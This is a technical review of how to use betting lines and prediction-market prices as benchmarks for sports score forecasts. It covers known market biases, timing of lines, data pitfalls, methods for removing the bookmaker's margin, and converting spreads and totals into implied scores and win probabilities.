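The best-known bias in NFL point spreads is the one Levitt found for home underdogs, which covered the spread more than half the time. Szalkowski and Nelson collect the cover rates, which were 58.1% from 1973 to 1979 and 52.5% from 1981 to 1996. In their own data for 2002 to 2011, home underdogs covered in 409 games and failed to in 396. That rate of 50.8% is well within chance of 50%, so the bias had probably disappeared by the 2000s. Their abstract gives 53.5% for the same period and calls it a winning strategy, but that figure comes from 28 games in which neither team was the favourite.

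Home favourites covered 47.9% of the time in the same ten seasons, over 1,704 games. That is about 1.7 standard errors below half and fits Dmochowski's finding that the spread exaggerated the margin for some groups of home favourites. Bookmakers who shade lines against popular teams would produce this pattern. More recent evidence suggests that any remaining bias against underdogs is tiny. Krieger and Shank (2026), in *Do Sportsbooks Accurately Price Money Line Odds?*, found that betting $110 against the spread on every NFL favourite lost $4.50 per game, while betting the same amount on every underdog lost $3.11. If the two bets had similar prices, the $1.39 gap means favourites covered about 49.7% of the time.

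In men's college basketball, bets on heavy underdogs were profitable between the 1996–97 and 2003–04 seasons, according to a study cited in *Building an NCAA mens basketball predictive model and quantifying its success*. Very large spreads are rare in the NFL but common in college sports, where a strong programme may play a much weaker one. A researcher who tests a model on college games should therefore check its results on games with large spreads separately.

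Totals have received less attention than spreads, and the largest bias is in the NBA. *Learning, Price Formation and the Early Season Bias in the NBA* (Baryla, Borghesi and colleagues, 2007) found that totals were significantly biased early in each season, while spreads were not. A simple rule would have won 56.72% of bets against the closing total. Bettors moved the totals in the right direction before the games but not far enough. Errors are plausible early in a season because nobody knows how fast the new line-ups will play, but a rule found in one stretch of seasons needs to be tested on later ones.

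Many apparent biases are luck, since anyone who checks enough subsets of games will find a lopsided one. *Sportsbook Pricing vs. Prediction Markets*, a personal project on the 2025 NFL season, reports that Seattle covered the spread in 16 of 20 games. A team with a 50% chance of covering each game has about a 1.2% chance of a record at least that uneven. But with 32 teams, roughly one season in three would produce at least one such record even if every line were perfect.

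### Opening or closing line

The closing line is the usual benchmark because it can reflect everything that bettors and bookmakers learned before the game. The strongest evidence for using it comes from the NBA. *Informed Traders and Price Variations in the Betting Market* (Gandar, Dare and colleagues, 1998) found that closing spreads predicted results significantly better than opening spreads. The changes from opening to closing were proportional to the errors in the opening lines and large enough to remove the opening lines' bias. *The Search for Informed Traders in the Totals Betting Market* (Gandar, Zuber and Dare, 2000) found the same for NBA totals. Bookmakers opened these lines on the day of the game, when little new information about the teams was likely to appear, so Stekler and colleagues attribute the improvement to informed bettors.

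In the NFL, where spreads move little, the opening and closing lines are hard to tell apart in accuracy. Szalkowski and Nelson ran their calculations with both and found no significant difference. In an earlier study they cite, the opening line had a slightly smaller mean squared error, but that difference was not significant either.

Moskowitz found that lines often move too far. In his NBA and NFL data, game results reversed roughly half of the movement between the opening and closing lines. If a spread moved from -4 to -6, the home team would on average win by about 5. He measured betting returns, so the conversion to points is approximate.

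This is hard to reconcile with the earlier NBA research. If exactly half of every move were wrong, the opening and closing lines would be equally accurate, and the number halfway between them would be more accurate than either. But in Gandar's data, the closing line was clearly more accurate than the opening line. Moskowitz's NBA data cover a different period, starting in 1999, after the first of those studies appeared. Errors in recorded closing lines can also look like overreaction, because a mistyped closing line seems to move away from the opening line and the result then seems to move back. Moskowitz reduced this risk by dropping games for which his two data sources gave different spreads.

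Baseball lines show some overreaction as well. *Inefficient Forecasts at the Sportsbook*, a study of four bookmakers and 3,681 games, found that a price change tended to be followed by one in the opposite direction. For weekend day games, the forecasts were significantly worse at the start of the game than 90 minutes earlier. Bouchard found that games with larger price moves had less accurate closing prices. The moves were not necessarily mistakes, since a game with a late change of pitcher may be harder to predict.

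Whether a line move reflects real information also seems to depend on who is betting. Krieger and Fodor (2013), in *Price movements and the prevalence of informed traders*, found that moves in college basketball were more likely to do so when neither team came from a major conference. Casual bettors mostly ignore those games, so informed bettors account for a larger share of the money.

The choice between the opening and closing lines makes little difference in an ordinary game. If the line moves by a point and half of that move is wrong, the closing line is off by half a point. Over a season, errors of that size raise the RMSE from 13.40 to 13.41. A researcher can reasonably use the closing line as the main benchmark for a forecast made just before the game, and the opening line, if available, as a check.

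### One bookmaker or an average

In theory, the best single line comes from a bookmaker who charges a low commission and lets informed customers bet enough to move the line, because a lower commission leaves less room for error. The 0.8-point error that can persist in an NFL spread assumes a price of -110. At -105, the break-even rate is 105/205 = 51.2%, and the same calculation gives 0.4 points.

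There is little evidence that bookmakers with smaller margins are more accurate in practice. Goto and colleagues compared the odds of five bookmakers and found no evidence that those with smaller margins were less accurate. That removes one worry about using them, but it doesn't show that they are better.

Averaging several bookmakers' prices reduces the influence of any one bookmaker's mistakes or unusual prices. In the 2025 NFL project, the average of seven bookmakers' moneylines was the most accurate of the 17 forecasts compared, with a Brier score of 0.210. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a win and 0 for a loss), so lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. Bet365's prices differed from the average much more than the other bookmakers' prices did.

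Averaging across bookmakers has two problems. First, bookmakers copy each other, as those in Strumpf's study did. Moskowitz describes Pinnacle, 5Dimes and BetCRIS as the three that set prices for the US market, so an average may include prices that their followers have not yet updated. Second, averaging the spreads discards the prices. A spread of -3 at -120 and a spread of -3.5 at even money can express nearly the same forecast, but the average of -3.25 omits the prices needed to see that.

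A good benchmark is either the line from one named low-commission bookmaker or the median of several bookmakers' lines recorded at the same time. The median is safer than the mean because one stale or mistyped line hardly affects it.

### Exchanges and prediction markets

On exchanges, including prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, customers trade with each other instead of betting against a bookmaker. A typical contract pays $1 if a team wins and nothing otherwise, so a price of 62 cents suggests a 62% chance of winning. Kalshi, a federally licensed US exchange, only began taking sports bets in early 2025, so most of the evidence is new.

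Angelini and De Angelis (2026), in *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?*, studied Kalshi prices for 1,421 NBA games between April 2025 and May 2026. They used the midpoint between the best prices offered to buyers and to sellers. The last prices before the game were more accurate than those 24 hours earlier and were well calibrated, meaning that teams priced at 70 cents won about 70% of the time.

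Polymarket's NBA prices are similar. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026), which published a large data set of Polymarket trades, tried to improve the pre-game prices by fitting a correction to earlier seasons. On 2,272 observations from the 2026 season, the uncorrected prices were slightly more accurate on all four measures.

Prediction markets also have biases, and a price's accuracy can depend on when it is recorded. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, examined more than 300,000 Kalshi prices from 2021 to April 2025, mostly for events outside sport. Buyers of contracts costing less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money. This is the favourite–longshot bias, in which contracts on unlikely outcomes cost too much and those on likely outcomes too little. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, analysed 23 million Kalshi trades on the winners of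 games. Prices were almost perfectly calibrated in the middle of a contract's life, but calibration worsened sharply as expiry approached.

Angelini and De Angelis found good calibration at the close, using the last price before tip-off, and the two results may be compatible. Trading on Kalshi continues during a game, so a contract's final trades take place when one team may be nearly certain to win. Someone who treats a contract's final Kalshi price as the closing line is using a forecast from the last minutes of the game.

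Direct comparisons between sportsbooks and prediction markets have produced mixed results. *Prediction Markets vs. Sportsbooks* (Cotti, 2026), a student thesis, compared Kalshi with the bookmaker DraftKings on 285 NFL games from the 2025–26 season. Kalshi was slightly more accurate, but most of the gap disappeared after adjusting for how the two quote their probabilities. Both became less accurate as the game approached, which is surprising but could be chance with only 285 games.

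*Sportsbook Pricing vs. Prediction Markets* covers the same number of games from the same season and finds the bookmakers more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.210 for their average and 0.222 for Polymarket. According to the project, the two sets of prices may come from different times, because Polymarket opens its markets weeks before the game and the bookmakers' closing prices come from just before kickoff.

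Prediction markets are already a reasonable benchmark for the probability that a team wins, at least in the NBA. They are less useful for predicting a score. In the 2025 NFL season, 75% of Polymarket's trading volume was in moneyline contracts, 18% in spreads and 5% in totals. For now, a score benchmark should use sportsbook lines.

### Matching the time of the forecast and the line

The same information must have been available for both the forecast and the line. The simplest way to ensure this is to record when each forecast was made and compare it with the most recent line posted at or before that time.

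The largest line move of the 2025 season came in Houston's week 5 game at Baltimore. According to *Sportsbook Pricing vs. Prediction Markets*, Baltimore opened as a 9.5-point favorite and Houston closed as a 3.2-point favorite, a move of 12.7 points. Houston won by double digits.

Suppose that a model predicted on Tuesday that Baltimore would win by 6, while the spread was still -9.5, and that Houston then won by exactly 10. The errors would be:

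| Forecast | Predicted home margin | Actual home margin | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model on Tuesday | +6 | -10 | 16 |
| Line on Tuesday | +9.5 | -10 | 19.5 |
| Closing line on Sunday | -3.2 | -10 | 6.8 |

The model beat Tuesday's line by 3.5 points but did worse than Sunday's closing line by 9.2 points. Bettors on Sunday may have had information that no model could have had on Tuesday. The project suggests that moves this large towards a visiting team usually follow injury news. Tuesday's line is therefore the fair comparison for judging the model. Comparing Tuesday's forecast with Sunday's line measures how much accuracy is lost by forecasting early.

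Such games are rare, but timing affects the season average too. Suppose the movement in NFL spreads between Tuesday and Sunday has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points and all of it reflects real information. If the closing line has an RMSE of 13.4, Tuesday's line has one of √(13.4² + 1.5²) = 13.48. A model as good as Tuesday's line would then appear 0.08 points worse than the market when compared with the closing line. That gap is small, but the gaps between good models and the line are often small too.

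The opposite mistake, comparing a late forecast with the opening line, makes a model look better than it is. A forecast made on Sunday morning can use injury announcements that came out after the line opened. This mistake is easy to make when testing on old games, because a data set may contain the final list of players for each game alongside a spread from six days earlier.

A closing line is still a useful benchmark for an earlier forecast, as long as the researcher describes it as a stricter standard. If a Tuesday forecast beats the Sunday closing line over many games, it has done so with less information.

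### Public data and its traps

Plenty of data is free, but few sources contain everything a comparison needs. Dmochowski published his NFL data for 2002 to 2022 with his code. It includes spreads, totals and prices from various bookmakers, along with the consensus line he used. The data files for *Inefficient Forecasts at the Sportsbook* are also public and suit research on timing because the study tracks each baseball line from opening to closing. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* provides individual Polymarket trades, which researchers can match to each game's start time.

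The most common problem is a line with no documented time. Pro Football Reference's *Vegas Lines* lists a spread and a total for every game a team played in a season, but not the bookmaker or the time of the line. These numbers are suitable for roughly checking the market's accuracy, but not for deciding whether a model's Tuesday forecast was better than the market's.

A line can also be much older than it looks. *Modeling the NFL Betting Market* collected DraftKings lines for the whole 2025–26 season before it began. A formula that added the two teams' ratings and a home advantage of 1.5 points explained 98% of the variation in the spreads. These early lines contained no news from the season, so a model tested on December games would beat them easily.

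Some data sets mix bookmakers. If a file takes the spread from one bookmaker and the total from another, or changes bookmaker halfway through, small differences between bookmakers can look like movement over time. Moskowitz combined data from Covers.com and SportsInsights.com, removed duplicate entries for half-time lines, and dropped the games for which the two sources listed different spreads (fewer than 1%). His results were the same when he averaged the two spreads instead.

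The sign of the spread also varies between sources. Pro Football Reference lists the spread relative to the team whose page it is on, with a positive number for an underdog. One team's page shows 4.0 for a game at New Orleans and 5.0 for a home game against the Los Angeles Chargers, so the home team's spread is -4.0 in the first game and +5.0 in the second. *Modeling the NFL Betting Market*, Szalkowski and Nelson, and Dmochowski use positive numbers for a home favourite.

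A few simple checks catch most of these errors. In the NFL, the predicted margin should average about +2.2, as it did in Dmochowski's data, because home teams have an advantage. The difference between the actual and predicted margins should have a standard deviation of about 13.4. If the researcher has reversed the sign of every spread, it will be about 18. A standard deviation far below 13, such as 10 over several seasons, suggests that some of the lines were recorded after kickoff.

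## Turning lines and prices into a predicted score

### From two lines to two scores

A spread and a total posted at the same time contain enough information to work out a predicted score. They give two equations with two unknowns:

away score + home score = total

away score - home score = home spread

The second equation holds because the home spread is the number of points that would make the two scores equal if added to the home team's. Adding the equations gives twice the away score, and subtracting the second from the first gives twice the home score, so

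away score = (total + home spread)/2

home score = (total - home spread)/2.

With the Lakers at -4.5 and a total of 210.5, the Lakers' implied score is (210.5 + 4.5)/2 = 107.5 and the Cavaliers' is (210.5 - 4.5)/2 = 103. Adams and colleagues solved the same equations to get the bookmakers' score forecast for their NBA games.

Implied scores often end in a half or a quarter, and there is no reason to round them. A spread of -4.5 with a total of 211 implies a score of 107.75–103.25. Rounding it to 108–103 would change the predicted margin from 4.5 to 5.

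A common mistake is to swap the signs in the two formulas. The Lakers game then comes out as 103 to 107.5, which makes the wrong team the predicted winner. Checking the total would not reveal the mistake, because the two scores still add up to 210.5, and the result looks like an ordinary basketball score.

Published work contains sign errors too. In *Predicting outcomes for games of skill*, Moreland and Superdock (2018) predict NFL scores from team ratings. They define the spread as a team's own points minus its opponent's, and note that this is the opposite of the bookmakers' convention. But they give the opponent's score as (spread - total)/2, which is -103 for a 4.5-point favourite and a total of 210.5. The formula should be (total - spread)/2. A sign error that swaps the two teams' scores is harder to notice than a negative score, and can go undetected through a whole analysis.

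Researchers can check each game's implied score against the moneyline. The team with the lower decimal price should have the higher implied score, except perhaps when the teams are almost even. If the two disagree in most games, the researcher has the spread's sign backwards. If they disagree in a tenth of games, the file probably mixes two sign conventions.

The conversion is exact for averages, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Moreland and Superdock therefore use the average margin and the average total. Medians don't add up this way, and the lines are closer to medians than to averages. In the NFL data from 2002 to 2022, the average combined score was 0.63 points above the average over/under total, so the implied scores were about 0.3 points per team too low as forecasts of the average score. The difference is small, but a researcher who compares RMSE to the second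 decimal place could estimate the correction from earlier seasons and add it.

### When the two sides have different prices

The posted spread is the bookmaker's forecast of the margin only if both sides have the same price. Suppose an NFL home team is listed at -3.5, with a price of -120 on the home team and +100 on the visitors. The higher price on the home team means the forecast margin is above 3.5 points.

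To find out how far above, the researcher first removes the vig. The implied probabilities are 120/220 = 0.545 for the home team and 100/200 = 0.5 for the away team, which add up to 1.045. Dividing 0.545 by this sum gives the home team a 0.522 chance of covering.

He then needs a distribution for the margin. If it follows a normal curve around the fair margin (the one that would make the bet 50–50), then

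fair margin = predicted margin from the line + *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*),

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the residual, *p* is the chance of covering, and Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the number of standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve below which a share *p* of it lies. For *p* = 0.522, that number is 0.0545. With *σ* = 13.86, an estimate from NFL games in the early 1980s, the fair margin is 3.5 + 13.86 × 0.0545, or about 4.25.

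The home spread to use in the linear system is therefore -4.25. If the total is 44.5 with equal prices on both sides, the implied score changes from 24–20.5 to about 24.4–20.1. Totals need the same adjustment when the over and under have different prices. If the over is at -115 and the under at -105, the over has a 51.1% chance, and with a standard deviation of 13.3 points the fair total is about 44.9.

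Like shading, these adjustments barely affect RMSE, but they matter when the researcher counts how often a model picks the right side of the spread. In games priced like this one, a model that always picks the more expensive side should be right 52.2% of the time, without using any other information about the teams.

Whole-number lines are harder because there are three possible results (the team covers, fails to cover, or pushes) but only two prices. For soccer, Hegarty and Whelan (2023), in *Forecasting Soccer Matches with Betting Odds*, set the chance of a refund to the share of matches with the same type of handicap that ended in one. The odds did not help them predict which matches those would be. The researcher then divides the remaining probability between the two teams in the usual way.

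Suppose the home team is at -3 with the same two prices, and 8% of such games end in a home win by exactly three. The home team then covers with probability 0.92 × 0.522 = 0.48, and the visitors cover with probability 0.44. Since neither is more than half, the median margin is exactly 3, although the prices are uneven. The normal-curve formula would put the forecast at about 3.75. The formula works less well around 3 and 7 because so many NFL games end with those margins that a change in price there corresponds to fewer points than usual.

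### Proportional, power and Shin

There are several ways to remove the vig. The simplest is to divide each outcome's implied probability *q* (one divided by its decimal price) by *S*, the sum of the implied probabilities over all the outcomes.

The proportional method is

*p* = *q*/*S*.

The proportional method is correct if a dollar bet has the same expected loss on every outcome. Hegarty and Whelan show that this assumption fails for bets on a home win, a draw or an away win. In 84,230 European soccer matches, bettors lost 17% of their stakes on the least likely tenth of these bets and 2% on the most likely tenth. Because of this favourite–longshot bias, the proportional method gives unlikely outcomes too much probability.

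The power method raises every implied probability to the same power,

*p* = *q*ᵏ,

and chooses *k* so that the results add up to one. Because the implied probabilities add up to more than one, *k* has to be greater than one, and this reduces small probabilities by a larger fraction than big ones.

Shin's method comes from the economist Hyun Song Shin's model of a bookmaker who knows that some of his customers have inside information. If insiders make up a share *z* of the betting, then

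*p* = [√(*z*² + 4(1 - *z*)*q*²/*S*) - *z*] / [2(1 - *z*)].

Again, the researcher searches for the *z* that makes the probabilities add up to one. Pitcan (2026), in *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?*, fitted *z* to 17,479 sets of odds on Italian soccer and got a median of 1.7% and a maximum of 6.1%. With only two outcomes, the formula reduces to subtracting half the excess from each implied probability, *p* = *q* - (*S* - 1)/2, so no search is needed.

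Goto and colleagues propose a fourth method. They treat each implied probability as an estimate with a standard error and lower all of them by the same number of standard errors. With their choice of standard error, this gives

*p* = *q* - *c*√(1 - *q*),

where *c* is the excess *S* - 1 divided by the sum of the √(1 - *q*) terms.

The table shows the favourite's probability under each of the four methods for the NFL spread above, Whelan's Orlando moneyline and an invented game with a very strong favourite.

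| Bet | Prices | Proportional | Shin | Power | Equal standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFL spread | -120 and +100 | 52.2% | 52.3% | 52.3% | 52.3% |
| Orlando moneyline | -290 and +235 | 71.4% | 72.3% | 72.7% | 72.8% |
| Very strong favourite | -2000 and +1000 | 91.3% | 93.1% | 94.3% | 94.4% |

For the spread, the choice of method changes the fair margin by only about 0.05 points. It matters much more for the strong favourite, where the underdog's chance of winning is 8.7% with the proportional method and 5.6% with the method of Goto and colleagues.

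Their study is the largest direct comparison of these methods. It covers 90,014 soccer matches from 2012 to 2024, with odds from five bookmakers. It measures each set of probabilities by log loss, the average log score with its sign reversed, so lower is better. The proportional method was worst at all five bookmakers. The method of Goto and colleagues was best at three, and the power method was best at the other two, Bet365 and William Hill.

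The gap between the proportional method and the best one was small, ranging from 0.0002 at Pinnacle, which has low margins, to 0.0013 at Interwetten. At Interwetten, the typical (geometric mean) probability given to the actual result was 36.58% with the proportional method and 36.62% with the best one.

The proportional method's one advantage was that it predicted about the right number of draws at every bookmaker. All the methods that correct for the favourite–longshot bias tended to predict too few. Goto and colleagues suggest that the bias is weaker for draws. A draw is usually an unlikely result, so a method that lowers the probability of every unlikely result lowers it too much for draws.

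Matter of Stats' *Removing Vig from Bookmaker Prices* also supports the proportional method. It tested several methods on 2,375 games of Australian football, a high-scoring sport in which draws are rare. The proportional method was well calibrated with closing prices, even for very strong favourites and underdogs, but did worse with opening prices in a few seasons.

The type of bet also seems to matter. For the same 84,230 matches, Hegarty and Whelan found no favourite–longshot bias in the Asian handicap, soccer's version of the point spread, and the proportional method (adjusted for refunds) gave unbiased probabilities. They note that low-margin bookmakers who accept well-informed customers dominate the handicap market, while bookmakers who restrict such customers dominate the market for bets on wins and draws.

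The proportional method is good enough for spreads and totals. For moneylines with a strong favourite, or for win, draw and loss odds, a researcher should try at least two methods and check that the comparison with the model leads to the same conclusion under each. A poor conversion makes the benchmark easier to beat, and *A Comment on the Bias of Probabilities Derived From Betting Odds* (Štrumbelj, 2016) found that the choice of method could reverse the conclusions of studies that use odds to measure how uncertain a match is.

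A researcher with odds and results from earlier seasons can estimate the correction instead of assuming it. Goto and colleagues fitted a version of the power method that raises the implied probabilities to a power and then divides the results by their sum. A power of one gives the proportional method. The fitted powers ran from 1.06 at Pinnacle to 1.15 at Interwetten, so the odds at all five bookmakers showed some favourite–longshot bias.

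### Baseball, where the handicap is always 1.5

Because every baseball favourite has a spread of -1.5, the linear system gives a home favourite with a total of 8.5 an implied score of 5 to 3.5 whether it is slightly or much better than its opponent. In Dmochowski's 2026 baseball data, the home team's chance of covering ranged from 39% to 67% after removing the vig, and the linear system would not account for this variation.

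A rough solution is to apply the same shift as in the NFL example. Suppose one home favourite has a 40% chance of covering -1.5 and another has a 50% chance. If run margins have a standard deviation of about four, their fair margins differ by about 0.25 × 4 = 1 run, which is a large difference in a sport where the typical total is eight or nine runs.

The normal curve is a crude approximation at such low scores, because margins are whole numbers and a game can't end with a margin of zero. A better method is to choose a probability distribution for each team's score and find the average scores that reproduce the bookmaker's prices. Soccer forecasters have done this for decades.

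### Solving for two scoring rates in soccer

The usual distribution for soccer goals is the Poisson distribution, which describes how often something happens when it occurs at random at a steady average rate. If a team's average is *λ*, the probability that it scores exactly *x* goals is

*λ*ˣe^(-*λ*)/*x*!.

*Ranking soccer teams on basis of their current strength* (2017) credits Maher with first suggesting the Poisson distribution for soccer scores, in 1982. He assumed that the two teams' goals are independent, so the probability of a 2–1 result is the probability that the home team scores two multiplied by the probability that the away team scores one. Adding up the probabilities of all results in which the home team scores more gives its chance of winning, and the same method gives the chances of a draw and an away win.

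The model has two unknowns, the home team's rate *λ* and the away team's rate *μ*, so it takes two prices to find them. The price of the total gives their sum. Suppose that the line is 2.5 goals and the over and the under have the same price, so that each has a 50% chance. The sum of two independent Poisson counts is another Poisson count, with mean *T* = *λ* + *μ*, and the under wins if there are zero, one or two goals. Therefore

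e^(-*T*)(1 + *T* + *T*²/2) = 0.5,

which gives *T* ≈ 2.67.

The average number of goals is thus higher than the posted 2.5, and someone who put 2.5 into the linear system would underestimate it by about 0.17 per match. The average also changes with the prices, even when the line stays at 2.5. With the over at 1.80 and the under at 2.05 in decimal prices, the over has a 53.2% chance and the average rises to 2.81.

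The researcher then uses the price of a home win to divide the goals between the teams. Suppose the odds are 1.90 for a home win, 3.80 for a draw and 3.80 for an away win. After the proportional correction, the probabilities are 50%, 25% and 25%. The researcher can start with equal scoring rates and move goals from the away team to the home team, keeping the sum at 2.67, until the model gives the home team a 50% chance of winning. This happens at *λ* ≈ 1.61 and *μ* ≈ 1.07, so the implied score is 1.61 to 1.07. The model also gives a draw and an away win about 25% each, which matches the corrected probabilities for those outcomes, even though they weren't used to divide the goals.

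Two prices are enough to find both teams' scoring rates only if they contain different information. In *Combining historical data and bookmakers' odds in modelling football scores*, Egidi, Pauli and Torelli (2018) used seven bookmakers' odds to find scoring rates for matches in four European leagues, and combined them with rates estimated from past results. The paper gives two conditions for finding the rates from the odds. The model's probability that the home team wins or draws must match the odds, and so must its probability that the away team wins. These probabilities always add up to one, so the two conditions are the same. For example, home and away rates of 1.61 and 1.07 goals give the away team a 25% chance of winning, but so do rates of 1.00 and 0.70, with about one goal fewer per match. Matching the home win and the draw separately would solve the problem, as would adding the over/under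 total.

The total is a better guide to the expected number of goals than the draw price. The chance of a draw does depend partly on scoring, because, as *The Market for English Premier League (EPL) Odds* (2016) shows, two evenly matched teams are less likely to draw when both score a lot. But the relationship is weak. For even teams that average 2.67 goals between them, the independent model gives a 26% chance of a draw. If the odds implied 29% instead, a researcher using the draw price would infer an average of only 2.22 goals.

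The independent model also tends to predict too few draws. *Fixing Match-Fixing* (2018) simulated 192 matches 15,000 times each and got draws in 21.3% of them, compared with 25.5% in the real results. That gap is about 1.4 standard deviations and could be luck in such a small sample, but it fits a pattern that the statisticians Dixon and Coles described in 1997. They found that the independent model misjudges low scores and corrected four of them. In Pitcan's notation, the probabilities are multiplied as follows:

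| Result (home–away) | Multiply its probability by |
|---|---|
| 0–0 | 1 - *λμρ* |
| 0–1 | 1 + *λρ* |
| 1–0 | 1 + *μρ* |
| 1–1 | 1 - *ρ* |

The number *ρ* comes from past results. A negative *ρ* makes 0–0 and 1–1 more likely and 1–0 and 0–1 less likely.

All four probabilities change by the same amount, two up and two down, so each team's average goals stay the same. The chance of more than 2.5 goals also stays the same, since all four results are under that line. The researcher can keep the total of 2.67 goals and only needs to divide it between the teams again. With *ρ* = -0.1, the chance of a draw rises from 25% to 27%, but the implied score changes very little. The scoring rates that keep the home team's chance of winning at 50% become 1.63 and 1.04.

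An Asian handicap can replace the home-win price. A home team at -0.5 covers exactly when it wins, so even prices at -0.5 also mean a 50% chance of winning, and Hegarty and Whelan found no favourite–longshot bias in the Asian handicap market. The price is needed as well as the handicap, because bookmakers set the handicap in quarter-goal steps and usually respond to betting by changing the price, whereas American bookmakers mostly move the spread. In Hegarty and Whelan's data, a tenth of the decimal prices were below 1.77 and another tenth were above 2.08.

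The same approach works for baseball, with the total and either the run line or the moneyline as the two prices. The Poisson distribution fits baseball less well because one hit can bring in several runs, which makes high and low scores more common than the distribution predicts. A distribution with a separate parameter for the variance, such as the negative binomial, is safer.

### The implied score is an unlikely result

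An implied score is an estimate of the centre of a distribution, and the actual score will almost never match it. The Lakers can't score 107.5 points, and even the whole-number scores close to the centre are very unlikely. Adams and colleagues report that an NBA team's score has a standard deviation of about ten points, and their model typically had a correlation of 0.4 between the two teams' scores. On a bivariate normal curve (a normal curve for two quantities at once), the probability of the single likeliest score is then about

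1/(2π × 10² × √(1 - 0.4²)) = 0.0017,

or one in 580. Over the 1,230 games of an NBA regular season, a forecaster who knew the exact distribution for every game and always named the likeliest score would be right about twice. Counting exact hits is therefore a poor way of comparing basketball forecasts.

In soccer, exact scores are more likely, and the most likely score can differ from the average. In the match with rates of 1.61 and 1.07, the most likely score is 1–1, with a probability of about 12%, followed by 1–0 with 11%. Rounding the rates gives 2–1, which has a probability of 9.5%. The most likely score is a draw even though the home team is the clear favourite, because the home team's chance of winning is divided among many more scores.

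Forecasts of 1–1 and 1.61 to 1.07 could thus reflect the same view of the match and still get different results on a measure of score error. In this example, the squared errors of the two teams' scores add up to 2.67 on average for the forecast of 1.61 to 1.07, 2.83 for 2–1, and 3.05 for 1–1. A model that gives only whole-number scores would look up to 14% worse than the bookmakers here even if its underlying view of the match were just as good, so a researcher should ask it for average goals before comparing them.

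## Turning a predicted score into a probability forecast

To compare the implied score with a probabilistic model's forecast, a researcher has to put a distribution around the score and set its width by measuring how far the results of past games fell from the lines.

### Stern's normal curve

Stern (1991), in *On the Probability of Winning a Football Game*, examined NFL games from the 1981, 1983 and 1984 seasons. For each game, he subtracted the underdog's points and the spread from the favourite's points. He could not distinguish the distribution of these residuals from a normal curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 13.86 points.

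Later data gave similar results. Paine's *How Unexpected Was Cleveland's Shellacking Of Cincinnati?* repeated the calculation for 1978 to 2012 and found a standard deviation of 13.45. Very large misses and results very close to the spread were both slightly rarer than the normal curve predicts. Everson's *Teaching Regression using American Football Scores* found a mean of -0.34 and a standard deviation of 13.15 in 768 games from 2004 to 2006.

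The margin follows a normal curve better than the team scores do. Everson found that NFL team scores are skewed, with a long tail of high scores, because no team can score less than zero. Subtracting the away score from the home score mostly cancels the two tails. In the total they add up, which helps explain why the average NFL total is higher than the median.

### From a margin to a chance of winning

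Let *m* be the line's predicted margin and *s* the standard deviation of the residual. If the actual margin follows a normal curve around *m*, the home team wins when the residual is greater than -*m*. The probability of that is

P(home win) = Φ(*m*/*s*),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal curve that lies below *x* standard deviations above its mean.

With Stern's standard deviation of 13.86 points, a 3-point favourite is 3/13.86 = 0.216 standard deviations ahead and has a win probability of Φ(0.216) ≈ 0.59. A 7-point favourite is 0.505 standard deviations ahead and has a win probability of 0.69. Everson's estimate of 13.15 raises the 7-point favourite's probability to 0.70, so the choice between published NFL estimates makes little difference.

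By the same reasoning, the chance of winning by more than *k* points is Φ((*m* - *k*)/*s*). Paine applies this to Cincinnati's 21-point loss in a 2014 game, although his site's ratings had favoured the team by 8.5 points. With *s* = 13.65 for those ratings, the chance of a result at least that bad was Φ(-29.5/13.65), or about 1.5%.

The standard deviation has to be that of the residuals. A common mistake is to use the larger standard deviation of the margins themselves. This is minor in the NFL but serious in college football, where Sides and colleagues found a standard deviation of 21.01 for all margins in 2021 and 15.35 among games with similar spreads. A 7-point favourite would have a 63% chance of winning if the standard deviation were 21.01 and 68% if it were 15.35.

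Each sport also needs its own value for the standard deviation. *The variance of college basketball*, a blog post by drgreenandwhite (2019), found a standard deviation a little above 10 points for college basketball from 2004 to 2018. A 7-point favourite in that sport wins about three games in four.

Some forecasters use a logistic curve instead,

P(home win) = 1/(1 + e^(-*km*)),

and estimate *k* from past games. The two curves have the same slope for evenly matched teams when *k* is about 1.6/*s*. For Australian football, Matter of Stats' *The Relationship Between Expected Victory Margins and Estimated Win Probabilities* fitted a *k* of about 0.046 to bookmakers' prices and used a standard deviation of 34.5 points for the margin. Since 1.6/34.5 is also 0.046, the two methods nearly coincide. In the NFL, *k* would be about 0.12, and a 7-point favourite would have a 70% chance under either.

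### A distribution over both scores

A forecast of the whole score needs two more quantities, the standard deviation *σ* of each team's score around its implied score, and the correlation *ρ* between the two teams' errors. If *σ* is the same for both teams, then

variance of the margin = 2*σ*²(1 - *ρ*)

variance of the total = 2*σ*²(1 + *ρ*).

These formulas hold for any distribution, as MAFL Online's *Predicting Total Game Scores Versus Predicting Margins* points out. When *ρ* is positive, the two teams tend to beat or fall short of their implied scores together, so their errors partly cancel in the margin and add up in the total.

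A researcher can work backwards from the lines. If *s*ₘ is the standard deviation of the margin residuals and *s*ₜ that of the total residuals,

*σ*² = (*s*ₘ² + *s*ₜ²)/4

*ρ* = (*s*ₜ² - *s*ₘ²)/(*s*ₜ² + *s*ₘ²).

The table applies the formulas to three sports. The NFL and Australian football rows start from the margin and the total, and the NBA row starts from the team scores in Adams and colleagues' model.

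| League | Margin, *s*ₘ | Total, *s*ₜ | Team score, *σ* | Correlation, *ρ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFL, 2002 to 2022 | 13.4 | 13.3 | 9.4 | -0.01 |
| NBA | 11.0 | 16.7 | 10 | 0.4 |
| Australian football | 34.5 | 28 | 22 | -0.21 |

In the NFL, the line's errors for the two teams are almost unrelated. In the NBA they move together, which makes sense because both teams get more shots in a fast game and both keep scoring in overtime. In Australian football, one team tends to do worse than expected when the other does better. Matter of Stats' *Team Scores* measured that correlation directly and also got -0.21, with slightly larger standard deviations for the team scores, about 25 points.

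With equal variances, the margin and total residuals are uncorrelated, so the probability of an exact score is easy to write down. Call the two residuals *r*ₘ and *r*ₜ. Then, under a bivariate normal curve,

P(exact score) ≈ 1/(π*s*ₘ*s*ₜ) × exp(-½[(*r*ₘ/*s*ₘ)² + (*r*ₜ/*s*ₜ)²]).

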